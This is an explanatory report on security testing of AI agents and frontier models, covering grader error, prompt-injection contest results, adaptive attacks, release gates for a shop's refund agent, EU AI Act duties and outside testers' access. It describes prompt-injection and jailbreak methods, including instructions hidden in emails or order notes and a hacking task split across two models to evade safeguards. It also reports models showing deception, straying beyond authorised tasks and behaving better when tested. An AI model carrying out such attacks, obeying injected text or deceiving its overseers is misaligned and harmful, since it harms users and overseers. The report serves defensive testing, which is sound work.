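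The harshest figures come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026). The team compared four widely used graders with 6,642 human labels on replies from four open models under attack, and found that the graders did little better than chance. The sample makes graders look worse than they would on a whole scan, because people labelled only replies that an earlier grader had flagged, which left out the plain refusals that are easy to mark. The findings about repeated attacks are more useful to a buyer. One attack alters a request up to 10,000 times and keeps the reply that a grader scores as most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before the team corrected for false flags and the lowest afterwards. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged replies for each goal before counting it as broken. Using a panel of graders did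 not solve the problem, because the graders sometimes all made the same mistake.

Whole scanners also give different results. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) noted in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* that garak graded mainly by matching text, while PyRIT and Giskard, another open-source scanner, used language models. *After the Party* (2026) reports a much larger comparison of scanners that inspect files instead of sending probes. Three of them checked the same 61,990 add-ons for the agent project OpenClaw. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of the add-ons, but only 446 were flagged by all three. The scanner that flagged the most, which used a language model, caught only about 61% of the add-ons that the researchers' own reference check marked as suspect. A "no issues found" badge from any one of these tools is therefore weak evidence that an add-on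 is safe.

### What a clean result shows

Even if 300 probes produce no real failures after a person has thrown out the false flags, the true failure rate could still be above zero. If the target fails on a share p of all such probes, the chance of 300 clean replies in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 1%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. When no probe produces a real failure, dividing three by the number of probes gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

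Even at a success rate of 1% per try, an attacker with 500 independent tries has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). For the shop, each try is one email.

If the software reports no failures, that result is somewhat suspicious until someone has checked it. A grader that wrongly flags 5% of safe replies should flag about 15 out of 300. If it flags none, either its threshold for flagging a failure is higher than its validation suggested, or part of the test did not work.

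The calculation also assumes that each probe is an independent test, which is rarely true. If the 300 probes are 60 goals, each worded in five ways, and the target tends to refuse a goal however the attacker words it, the test is closer to 60 probes than 300, and the upper limit rises to about 5%. The limit also applies only to the kind of probe that the tester sent. Finding no failures with English prompts is no evidence about Bengali ones, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in use.

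Attackers' tries are not independent either. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's report on that model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3.1% of the time against a single attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of the 15 would have succeeded about 38% of the time. The gap probably exists because some scenarios are much harder than others, so an attacker who has failed several times on a hard one will probably keep failing. However, an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than one who keeps trying blindly, unless the shop blocks senders after a few suspicious emails. The 99% is therefore a rough guide to why small rates matter, not a forecast.

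Adaptive attack software improves by learning from its successful attacks, so it can fail to find vulnerabilities simply because no early attack succeeded. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for hardening agents, reports that this happened with most of the defended models it tested, and does not count the result as evidence that those models were robust. A buyer should treat a vendor's clean adaptive scan the same way, and ask whether the same attacker succeeds against a target with known weaknesses.

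### What two large contests found

Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection contest tested a situation much like the shop's. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports that 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. In each of 41 scenarios, an agent was partway through a task when it read an email, file or web page that the contestant partly controlled. The contestant had to make the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in its answer to the user. A program checked the action, and a language model checked the answer.

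After the organisers removed duplicates, 8,648 attacks had succeeded, or 3.2% of the 271,588 attempts. Contestants asked for a verdict on only 67,634 attempts, usually after seeing how the agent had responded, and 12.8% of those succeeded. Both rates are correct, and a vendor could put either in a headline.

The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Against Opus, contestants still achieved 13 of the 37 goals that counted (35%), and they achieved all 37 against Gemini. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so contestants would probably have achieved more goals in a longer contest.

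Unlike a stranger emailing the shop, contestants saw the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper limit for attacks that rely on a single message. Contestants also spread their effort unevenly across models, although the researchers found no clear link between the success rate against a model and the number of people attacking it. The paper's co-authors include staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose models were among the targets, and from the British and American government institutes.

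An earlier contest, run by the UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan in March and April 2025, was larger. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. Over 62,000 of the attempts, or 3.4%, succeeded. Gray Swan gives success rates of 1.47% to 6.49% for individual models. Every model eventually failed on every kind of behaviour the contestants targeted.

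The organisers then picked out 4,700 strong attacks and replayed them. Models failed on 20% to 60% of behaviours with one attack per behaviour, and most models failed on nearly all behaviours with ten. Attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. The higher rate is the relevant one for an agent that reads strangers' emails.

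Newer models resist these attacks better. Schneier on Security quotes figures showing that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 only 2.0% of the time. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of Gray Swan's indirect injection contest in April, June, July and August 2026. A vendor that still quotes the rates from the first round is describing models that most buyers have stopped using.

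### How far fixed attacks understate the risk

Many reports are based on a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can revise a message that fails. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on seven web-browsing agents, using malicious instructions that mostly came from live websites. Sent unchanged, the instructions worked on 0.5% to 4% of 1,024 tasks. When software rewrote the failed instructions using feedback from the agent, with up to 64 tries per task, they worked on 31% to 95%. Some of that increase comes from having up to 64 tries instead of one, but a real attacker can also try repeatedly.

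The ranking of the agents also changed. Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, looked like one of the safest on the fixed attacks at 0.6% but finished as the weakest at 95%. Claude Sonnet 5 started at 2% and finished as the strongest at 31%. Someone choosing between the two based only on the fixed attacks would have picked the weaker one.

*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes an earlier test of twelve defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Most of the defences failed over 90% of the time against attackers who adapted to them. An attack success rate measured with a fixed set of attacks is generally a lower limit, and a determined attacker may succeed ten or more times as often.

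The attacker's skill matters as well as its persistence. OpenAI trained an internal model, GPT-Red, to find prompt injections. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a copy of the Gray Swan contest. Human testers succeeded in 13%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. The upper limit from the contest therefore applies to people of the contestants' ability.

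### Why vendors' scores do not compare

Vendors choose their own attacks, number of tries, grader and unit of measurement, and each choice can change the score. In July 2026, F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of the security company F5, gave Claude Sonnet 5 a score of 93.08 on its security index. Three other published figures for the same model look quite different.

| Source | What the figure counts | Claude Sonnet 5 |
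|---|---|---|
| F5 Labs | Points on a security index (higher is safer) | 93.08 |
| Chen and colleagues | Tasks hijacked by unchanged web attacks | 2.05% |
| Schneier on Security, quoting Anthropic | Prompt injections that succeed within 15 attempts | 5.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | Tasks hijacked within 64 adaptive tries | 30.66% |

These figures don't contradict each other, but they can't be converted into one another. The AI developers' own reports are no easier to compare. According to a table in VentureBeat, Anthropic published injection results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, while OpenAI gave a single score on an internal test of known attacks. Google published no injection result for the models in the table.

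The same tester can rank the same models differently depending on the test. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested models from five large companies for the network-equipment maker Cisco, first with single messages and then with conversations. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, attacks on the 15 models succeeded 2% to 65% of the time with single messages and 8% to 88% of the time with conversations. The two tests also ranked the models differently. Amazon's Nova Micro failed on 65% of single messages but only 31% of conversations. The single-message figures are more relevant to a buyer whose product answers one email at a time, and the conversation figures are more relevant to a buyer with a chatbot.

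Scores are comparable when one tester runs the same attacks, with the same number of tries and the same grader, on every model. Gray Swan is attempting this with its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks, and it publishes the underlying results. The company says it pays for these evaluations itself and keeps control of the findings. Even under identical conditions, a grader can make more mistakes on some models than on others.

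### Signs of a weak report

A count of successful attacks is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, and a large count can mislead. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and two other universities compared two automated attackers on 560 tasks (Help Net Security, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, 2026). One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then trained one model to resist each collection and attacked both models with methods they had not seen. The model trained on the larger collection did worse in three of four tests, apparently because many of the attacks were the same few tricks reworded. Each comparison used only 40 difficult tasks, but Damianakis and Psounis cite a similar result. In that case, a search that reused what had worked succeeded more often than one that explored (45.5% against 40.0%) but found 24 distinct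 vulnerabilities instead of 81. A useful report therefore states how many probes and goals the tester tried, how many tries each goal got, how many probes ended in errors, and how many different weaknesses the successful attacks exposed.

The report should identify the grader and give its error rates on a sample of human-labelled replies from the customer's own system. If the vendor has never checked the grader, the customer can ask for the raw replies and label a random sample of about 50.

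Each finding needs the exact input, the reply, the trace of the agent's actions, and the model's version and settings. In Cisco's tests, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast failed in 88% of conversations with its reasoning mode off and 44% with it on. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful contest attacks on the same models, some of the attacks failed, so an engineer who tries an attack only once could wrongly close the finding.

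A single run cannot show whether a fix worked. Suppose the shop repairs its refund check, runs a new scan of 600 probes, and sees 36 flags instead of 48. Even if the repair did nothing, a difference that large would turn up by chance about one time in six, and more often if the probes are near-copies. The shop should run the same probes several times before and after the repair. If the flags that disappear are the refund ones and they don't return, the repair probably worked.

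## Testing in the release of an AI application

The refund fault in the shop's agent came from a design decision, so someone could have found it before any code existed. A company that rents a model cannot retrain it, but does decide what the agent reads, what the agent can do and when the product goes live. The shop can test those decisions cheaply and often during development, and save the expensive tests for the weeks before launch.

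### Design and development

At the design stage, the shop writes a threat list. It gives the worst outcome for each thing the agent reads and each action it can take, and what would prevent that outcome. OWASP advises assuming that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions and limiting what the model can do when that happens, Infosecurity Magazine reports. So for each item, the shop asks what would happen if the model did exactly what a stranger's email told it to. With the refund tool, the shop would pay any card number in the email. An engineer who saw that on the list would probably take the card number out of the tool, which is easier at this stage than after other software depends on it.

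Published lists help the shop's staff spot risks they might otherwise overlook. One such risk is unbounded consumption, which means using a system so heavily that it fails or runs up a large bill. It rose from tenth to sixth place on OWASP's list in 2026. For example, a prankster could send the agent 10,000 long emails in a night. A scan that only grades replies would not detect the problem, because every reply could be harmless. OWASP recommends a quota on requests from any one source.

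Once the shop has code, it runs a small set of tests on every change to the code or the prompt. In its guide for customers moving from its discontinued Evals product to Promptfoo, OpenAI (2026) suggests keeping the tests beside the application's code and running them in continuous integration, which checks each change automatically. Forty tests might be enough for the shop. They would include the worst attack goals in plain form, every attack that has worked before, and a dozen ordinary customer requests, because attack tests alone would not catch an agent that refused all refunds. Running each test three times makes 120 probes, which would cost about $2 at the prices assumed for the 600-probe scan.

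False alarms can make such a set useless. If the grader wrongly fails 1% of good replies, at least one of the 120 probes will fail on about 70% of harmless changes (1 − 0.99¹²⁰), and engineers will learn to ignore the result. Most of the grading should therefore rely on rules, such as a check on which card received the refund. OpenAI advises validating any grader that a team recreates in Promptfoo, especially one that uses a language model, before using it to decide whether a change has made the system worse.

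### The launch scan and human testers

The full scan should cover the exact version the shop intends to launch, with the model, prompt, tools and documents frozen. If someone edits the prompt afterward, the scan will not have covered the version customers use.

Some platforms now prepare part of the paperwork. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) describes how Dreadnode's software maps the problems it finds to OWASP's list and to the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The shop still has to decide whether to launch.

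Because the agent moves money, human testers should attack it as well. Their time is expensive, so they should not repeat the software's work. The shop can give them the threat list, the scan results and the traces, and ask for attacks that combine several steps. For example, a tester might place a real order, hide an instruction in its delivery notes, and email a week later asking the agent to check the order. The email contains no malicious instruction, so a filter on incoming mail would let it through. A scan that plants instructions only in emails would also miss this attack. A staff chatbot that only answers questions about the holiday policy can reasonably be released without human testing.

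### Setting the release gate

A release gate is a rule that blocks a release until the product achieves stated test results. The team should write the rule before the scan, because as the launch date approaches it will be tempted to set a threshold that its results just meet.

A single threshold for the whole scan makes a poor gate, since hundreds of harmless passes can hide a few disasters. Separate thresholds by severity work better. The shop's might look like this:

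| Severity | Examples | What blocks the release | Who may grant an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Refund to a stranger's card, disclosure of another customer's data | One confirmed success | Nobody |
| High | Unauthorised discount, false price | More than 2% of probes in the category | Heads of security and customer service together, for 30 days |
| Medium | Disclosure of the agent's internal instructions | More than 10% of probes in the category | Product manager |

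The critical row covers harm that the shop cannot undo, such as revealing an address to a stranger. A wrong price is not in that row because the shop can correct it and apologise.

Even if no successes are allowed, the test cannot show that an irreversible failure will never happen. Each category has 75 probes, and 75 clean results are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4%. The gate for critical failures should therefore also require a control in ordinary code that prevents the action whatever the model does. Engineers can test that control like any other software and get the same result each time. The 2% threshold also needs a larger sample, because showing that a rate is below 2% takes about 150 reasonably varied probes, all with clean results.

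Ready-made release gates need adapting. *OWASP LLM Security Testing Checklist (2026)*, a list published online by the engineer serhiismetanskyi, labels each test P0 (a must-pass gate), P1 (high priority) or P2 (recommended). It rates explicit approval for high-risk actions only P1, which seems too lenient for an agent that pays refunds. One P0 test requires that jailbreaks fail even with repeated retries, but it has no clear pass or fail result until the team decides how many retries to allow.

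Whoever grants an exception needs the authority to refuse it, and should not be the person whose launch depends on it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says teams often offer an organisation chart as evidence of human oversight of high-risk systems, when they need to show a named reviewer, that person's power to decide, the trigger for stepping in and the route for escalating a problem. An exception record could include the same details, along with the failed input and reply, the reason for launching anyway, the temporary safeguard and an expiry date.

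The shop should also keep a record of each release that passes. The record should list the versions of the model, prompt and tools; the number of goals and tries; the grader and its error rates; and the thresholds with the date they were set. Without that date, a later reader can't tell whether the shop set the thresholds before it saw the results.

### Hold, fix or ship

The shop's scan flagged 8% of probes, and the corrected rate was about 3.5%. A single threshold of 5% would have stopped the launch at the raw rate but allowed it at the corrected one, and neither rate shows what the failures were.

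A reviewer reads all 48 flagged replies and discards the 29 false alarms. Suppose the other 19 are six refunds to a card number in the email, two disclosures of another customer's address, four promises of discounts the shop never offered, and seven disclosures of internal instructions.

The shop has to hold the launch because of the eight critical failures. The four false promises are 5% of the tests in their category, above the 2% limit, so they need a fix or an exception. The seven disclosures are 9% of the tests in theirs, which is a pass, and the shop logs them for later.

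The grader probably also missed about two real failures among the 552 passes. A rule that checks every refund in the traces would catch a missed payment, so the reviewer's remaining time is better spent on replies that mention customers' details.

Rather than hold the whole product, the shop could launch a version that answers questions about delivery and returns but has no refund tool or access to customer records. None of the eight critical failures could happen in that version. The agent could still promise discounts, so the shop would need an exception for that, perhaps with staff spending the first 30 days reading every reply that mentions a price.

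### Fixes and their order

The best fixes still work when an attacker has fooled the model, so they come first.

**The shop narrows the agent's permissions.** It rewrites the refund tool to accept only an order number and refund the card the customer originally used. It also limits the agent to the records of the customer who wrote the email, after ordinary code has confirmed who that is. These changes stop all eight critical failures, however the attacker words the request. The drawback is that a customer whose card has expired now has to deal with a person.

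A customer could still trick the agent into refunding an item that was never returned, so a member of staff can approve refunds above, say, £50. Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* lists human approval of consequential actions as a defence against prompt injection. The approval screen should show the order and the original email, taken directly from the shop's systems, because the agent's summary might repeat the attacker's claim that a manager has already agreed. The limit also has to be high enough that staff see few requests, because someone who approves 300 refunds a day will stop reading them.

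The shop can **change the prompt** to label email text as untrusted and tell the agent never to offer discounts. This is quick and may well reduce the false promises, but the model can still fail to follow the instructions. A stricter prompt can also make the agent refuse genuine customers' requests, which is why the small test set includes ordinary ones.

The shop can add a filter, a separate program that blocks suspicious emails or replies. Suppose the shop gets 2,000 emails a day, ten of them hostile, and the filter catches 90% of the hostile ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Each day it will block nine attacks and about 20 genuine customer emails, so someone has to read the blocked mail.

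**Changing the model** can be worthwhile because some models resist hidden instructions much better than others. This option comes last because the shop's test results are for the old model, so the shop would have to start testing again.

After the fixes, the shop replays the successful attacks many times and runs a new scan that includes at least 150 probes for unauthorised promises. The agent can launch if the scan finds no critical failures or false promises and the code controls pass their tests.

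### Why a filter can look better than it is

Suppose the shop trains a filter on the 19 successful attacks and then repeats the 600 probes. The filter blocks all 19, and the report shows a failure rate of zero. But the filter was trained on those attacks, so the result doesn't show whether it would stop a new one.

Setting aside some of the attacks for the retest helps only if the shop divides them properly. The scan sent each goal in five versions, so if four go into training and the fifth into the test, the filter may simply recognise the goal. All five should go on the same side, and ideally the test should include delivery methods that the training set lacks. In the Waterloo study, reworded copies of the same tricks also seem to have weakened the defence trained on the larger collection.

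The retest should also let the attacker adapt to the filter, since fixed attacks understate the risk. A buyer should be especially careful when one vendor runs the scan, sells the filter and then measures the improvement. An engineer can make the same mistake without training, by editing the prompt until the 19 known attacks stop working.

### Retesting and monitoring

An application can become unsafe after launch, even if no one attacks it in a new way, because the company running it adds a tool or the supplier updates the model. The amount of retesting should depend on what changed.

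| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| Prompt wording | The small test set, then the scan categories that the new wording affects |
| New tool or wider permission | The threat list and a full scan, with human testers if the tool moves money or data |
| New model or version | A full scan, the ordinary customer requests and a new check of the grader |
| New filter | Fresh attacks aimed at the filter, and a sample of genuine emails |
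| New grader | Grading of the stored replies, with no new attacks |

The shop should check the grader again after a model change, because the grader may make more mistakes on one model's replies than on another's. Some suppliers update a model without changing its name, so the shop should ask for a fixed version and schedule regular scans even if it gets one.

Monitoring can catch problems that the tests missed. The shop could start by giving the agent 5% of its email and capping total daily refunds in code. It should decide in advance when to stop using the agent. For instance, if refunds reach twice the usual daily total, the software could switch off the refund tool and send the emails to staff.

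Security companies sell more elaborate tools for monitoring and stopping agents. Fiddler, which CrowdStrike agreed to buy in November 2026, traces an agent's decisions, flags changes in its behaviour and keeps records for audits, according to Otto. CrowdStrike has also announced a control for stopping any agent, and its chief executive, George Kurtz, stresses that it sits outside the model, where the agent cannot override it. The shop's switch should also sit outside the model. The shop should add any attacks it finds through monitoring to the small test set.

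### What OWASP and NIST ask

OWASP's list names risks and suggests defences but sets no pass mark. Strobes' *OWASP Top 10 Risk Mitigations for LLMs and Gen AI Apps 2025* reports that the 2025 edition recommended regular penetration tests and attack simulations that treat the model as untrusted. OWASP gives detailed advice on method in two separate publications, the AI Testing Guide and the GenAI Red Teaming Guide, which Respan mentions. A vendor that claims "OWASP coverage" may therefore have sent only a few probes for each of the ten risks.

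NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under the measure function (section 6.3), organisations should test systems before deployment and regularly in operation, report the uncertainty in the results and document them formally. In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which has pre-deployment testing as one of its four main concerns. The suggested actions reproduced by myctrl.tools include recording the range of conditions in a red-team exercise and using such exercises to compare a system's claimed performance with its actual performance.

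NIST is revising the framework. The White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, which should not affect the advice on security testing. Neither NIST nor OWASP gives a number the shop could use as a threshold.

### What the EU AI Act asks

The testing rules for applications in the EU's AI Act cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and they do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Separate rules, which have applied since August 2025, require developers of general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing of the models that pose the greatest risk. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

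| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child abuse material; end of the grace period for marking AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
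| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices |

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act has no separate category for agents, so the ordinary rules for AI systems apply to them. A refund agent is probably not high-risk, but the shop must still tell customers that they are writing to an AI. It can add a check for this to its small test set.

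A new use could make the agent high-risk. If the shop let it decide which customers may pay in instalments, that would probably count as assessing creditworthiness. A telephone version that inferred emotions from callers' voices could also qualify, since the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists emotion recognition among its high-risk examples. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, involving a person in the decision would not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category. The Commission had not adopted the final guidelines by 20 November 2026.

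For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 9* text requires something close to the shop's release gate. The provider, which is the company that develops the system and puts it into use under its own name, must test it before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance to suit the system's purpose. The provider must also judge the remaining risk acceptable. Fixes follow a similar order to the shop's, with design changes first, as far as technically feasible, then controls, then information and training for users. Article 9 does not require an outside tester. Under *Article 15*, the system must also resist outsiders who try to exploit its weaknesses, including through inputs that make the model err, which seems to cover prompt injection.

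Companies that only use a high-risk system have lighter duties than its provider. Under *Article 26* of the EU AI Act, they must monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk, report serious incidents and keep its logs for at least six months. Providers also need a monitoring plan, for which the Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

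Under Article 25, a company that turns someone else's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then tell the company about known failure modes and give it access for testing, unless that provider had clearly ruled out high-risk use. The shop should therefore read its supplier's terms before adding the instalment feature.

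Launching early offers only limited protection from the new rules. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that AI systems change often, and in June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification. A company that replaces its model every few months may therefore lose the exemption.

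### How many companies test before launch

It is hard to say how common these practices are. When OpenAI (2026) announced its purchase of Promptfoo, it said that more than 25% of Fortune 500 companies trusted Promptfoo's tools. That suggests wide interest among the largest American companies, but the figure comes from the buyer and could include companies where a single team tried the software once.

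Citadelo, a security firm, reports that OWASP drew on 7,714 incidents for its 2026 list, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. Incident records like these can't give a testing rate either, because they leave out products that someone tested and repaired before launch. Some incidents would probably have happened even if the product had been scanned. The toilet-paper company's agent, for example, confirmed a false price that came from the company's own email, and a search for hostile inputs could easily have missed that.

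Legal 500 recommends that companies start with an inventory of the AI systems they develop and buy. A company without one has probably launched some systems that nobody tested, so this legal advice is weak evidence that many companies still release AI systems without testing them all.

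## Outside testers in the release of a frontier model

The shop rents its model, so it relies on tests that the model's developer ran or commissioned before release. Frontier developers describe this work in a system card, a long report published with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared within three days of each other in September 2026. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house, and both companies brought in outside testers for particular subjects.

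### Who the developers hire

Irregular tested how well Astra could hack, and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested the model's knowledge of viruses and laboratory work. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, looked for lies and sabotage. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether the model would go beyond its instructions and how easily an overseer could follow its reasoning. Four private red-teaming firms, which OpenAI does not name, tried to bypass the safeguards with jailbreaks.

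Anthropic had METR assess how far its model could automate AI research. It contracted Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs to attack the safeguards against hacking, and Gray Swan ran its Shade attacker on two more sets of tasks.

Most of this work concerns catastrophic misuse or the model's own conduct. The test closest to the shop's problem is one Gray Swan ran for OpenAI, using 1,810 attacks from its indirect prompt injection contest. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

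### Two sets of access terms

The two cards describe the terms in different amounts of detail.

| | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Near-final version for Apollo; pre-release and "helpful-only" versions for SecureBio | Mythos 5.1 for METR; Fable 5.1 for the firms attacking safeguards |
| Time | Three days for Apollo; a "limited amount" for the UK institute | Ten business days for METR; about 74 hours of work by Trajectory Labs |
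| Safeguards | Off for SecureBio's capability tests; on for Gray Swan and the jailbreak testers | Off for METR; on for the firms attacking them |
| Model's written reasoning | Visible to Apollo on two of the three days | Visible to METR throughout |
| Payment | No terms given | Safeguard testers described as "contracted"; no fees given |
| Publication | OpenAI summarises the findings; Irregular also published its own | METR's findings in its own words; Anthropic summarises the rest |

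Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. In a helpful-only version, the developer has changed the model itself, training it to answer requests that the public version would refuse.

Testers need such versions for capability evaluations because the score counts refusals as wrong answers. One of OpenAI's own biology tests asks about practical laboratory know-how, and OpenAI treats a score of 80% as a sign of a worrying level of skill. Astra scored 63%, but would have scored 90% if every refusal had been a correct answer. The true figure lies somewhere between the two, and a tester who could only use the public model could not narrow the range.

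Jailbreak testers need the safeguards on because they are trying to get past them, but extra information also helps. OpenAI gave its four outside firms a testing interface that showed which layer of protection had blocked an attempt. Its own staff had more information, including the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. One measured part of their automated search used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips. The in-house searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them. The four outside firms found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI may have judged the two sets of results differently, but the unequal access probably explains part of the gap.

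### Who judges and publishes the findings

Trajectory Labs sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that its policy allows the work in one of them. In the other ten, the testers split a hacking task into harmless-looking pieces and never showed Fable the target or the overall aim. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit after a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models to do about as well without Fable's help.

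That expectation may be right, but Anthropic reports no test of it. Without one, Trajectory Labs' headline result of no universal jailbreak (a single method that works on many different requests) covers only part of the risk. An attacker can also use two models. Anthropic does describe the candidate breaks in enough detail for a reader to disagree. OpenAI's account of its four firms omits their names and the number of attempts they made.

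In its executive summary, Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own judgement that the risk from automated AI research is low. In its full statement, reprinted in the card, METR explains that it did not set out to check compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Its assessment was preliminary and rested mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. METR also used a source it could not disclose. It concluded that the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, which supports Anthropic's judgement, but on narrower grounds than the summary suggests.

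Irregular also published its results on its own site. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the same main figure as OpenAI's card, with GPT-6 Astra solving 86 of 226 hacking challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solving 34. Separate publication by the tester makes it harder for a developer to select only the flattering results, although a hired tester has a reason to be tactful.

### What outside testing has changed

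The most detailed account of results is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which covers the company's work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It is the developer's own account, and OpenAI plainly wanted to promote such partnerships, but it describes specific faults and repairs.

In July 2025 CAISI attacked the released version of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could use a computer and websites on a person's behalf. Its team had received early access to learn how the system worked. The team found two software vulnerabilities that looked useless at first because OpenAI's other protections blocked them. The team then combined the two with an attack that hijacked the agent itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the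 computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report.

A conventional security test could easily have found the two flaws and dismissed them, as CAISI nearly did. This outside test improved the product, but only after its release to customers.

The UK institute started earlier, in May 2025, and concentrated on safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it unusually deep access, including unreleased prototypes of safeguards, helpful-only models, its internal policy on biological misuse and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off selected protections so that the testers could attack one layer at a time, and suspended the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week. After each round of attacks, OpenAI strengthened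 the safeguards and the institute attacked again.

The testing continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies or retrain its classifiers. In one group of faults, the product's configuration let harmful content enter or leave without triggering moderation. The institute also found universal jailbreaks against the monitors, and OpenAI used them to measure and improve the monitors.

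OpenAI reports that the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so an ordinary attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing. Criminals might not have been able to use every flaw in the dozen reports, since they would not have had the institute's access. But several months of attack and repair clearly gave OpenAI more findings to act on than a few days of testing just before a launch.

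Testing what a model can do sometimes leads to fixes in other software. While testing Astra, Irregular saw it exploit previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One flaw let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used cloud database. OpenAI reports that Irregular is disclosing the flaws responsibly, which normally means telling the makers privately so that they can fix them before the flaws are made public.

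### Whether an outside tester has delayed a release

There is no clear public case of an outside tester delaying the release of a frontier model. The best-documented delays came from developers' own tests. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

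OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because internal evaluations left it unable to rule out "critical" hacking skill, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. It released Astra to the public about four weeks after that report.

The closest an outside tester has come to vetoing a release was in 2025, when Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, found a high rate of deception and advised against releasing it, according to Anthropic's system card. Anthropic released a later version, which it judged to have overcome the problem. Because Apollo's warning was about a model still in training, the card does not show whether the warning changed the launch date.

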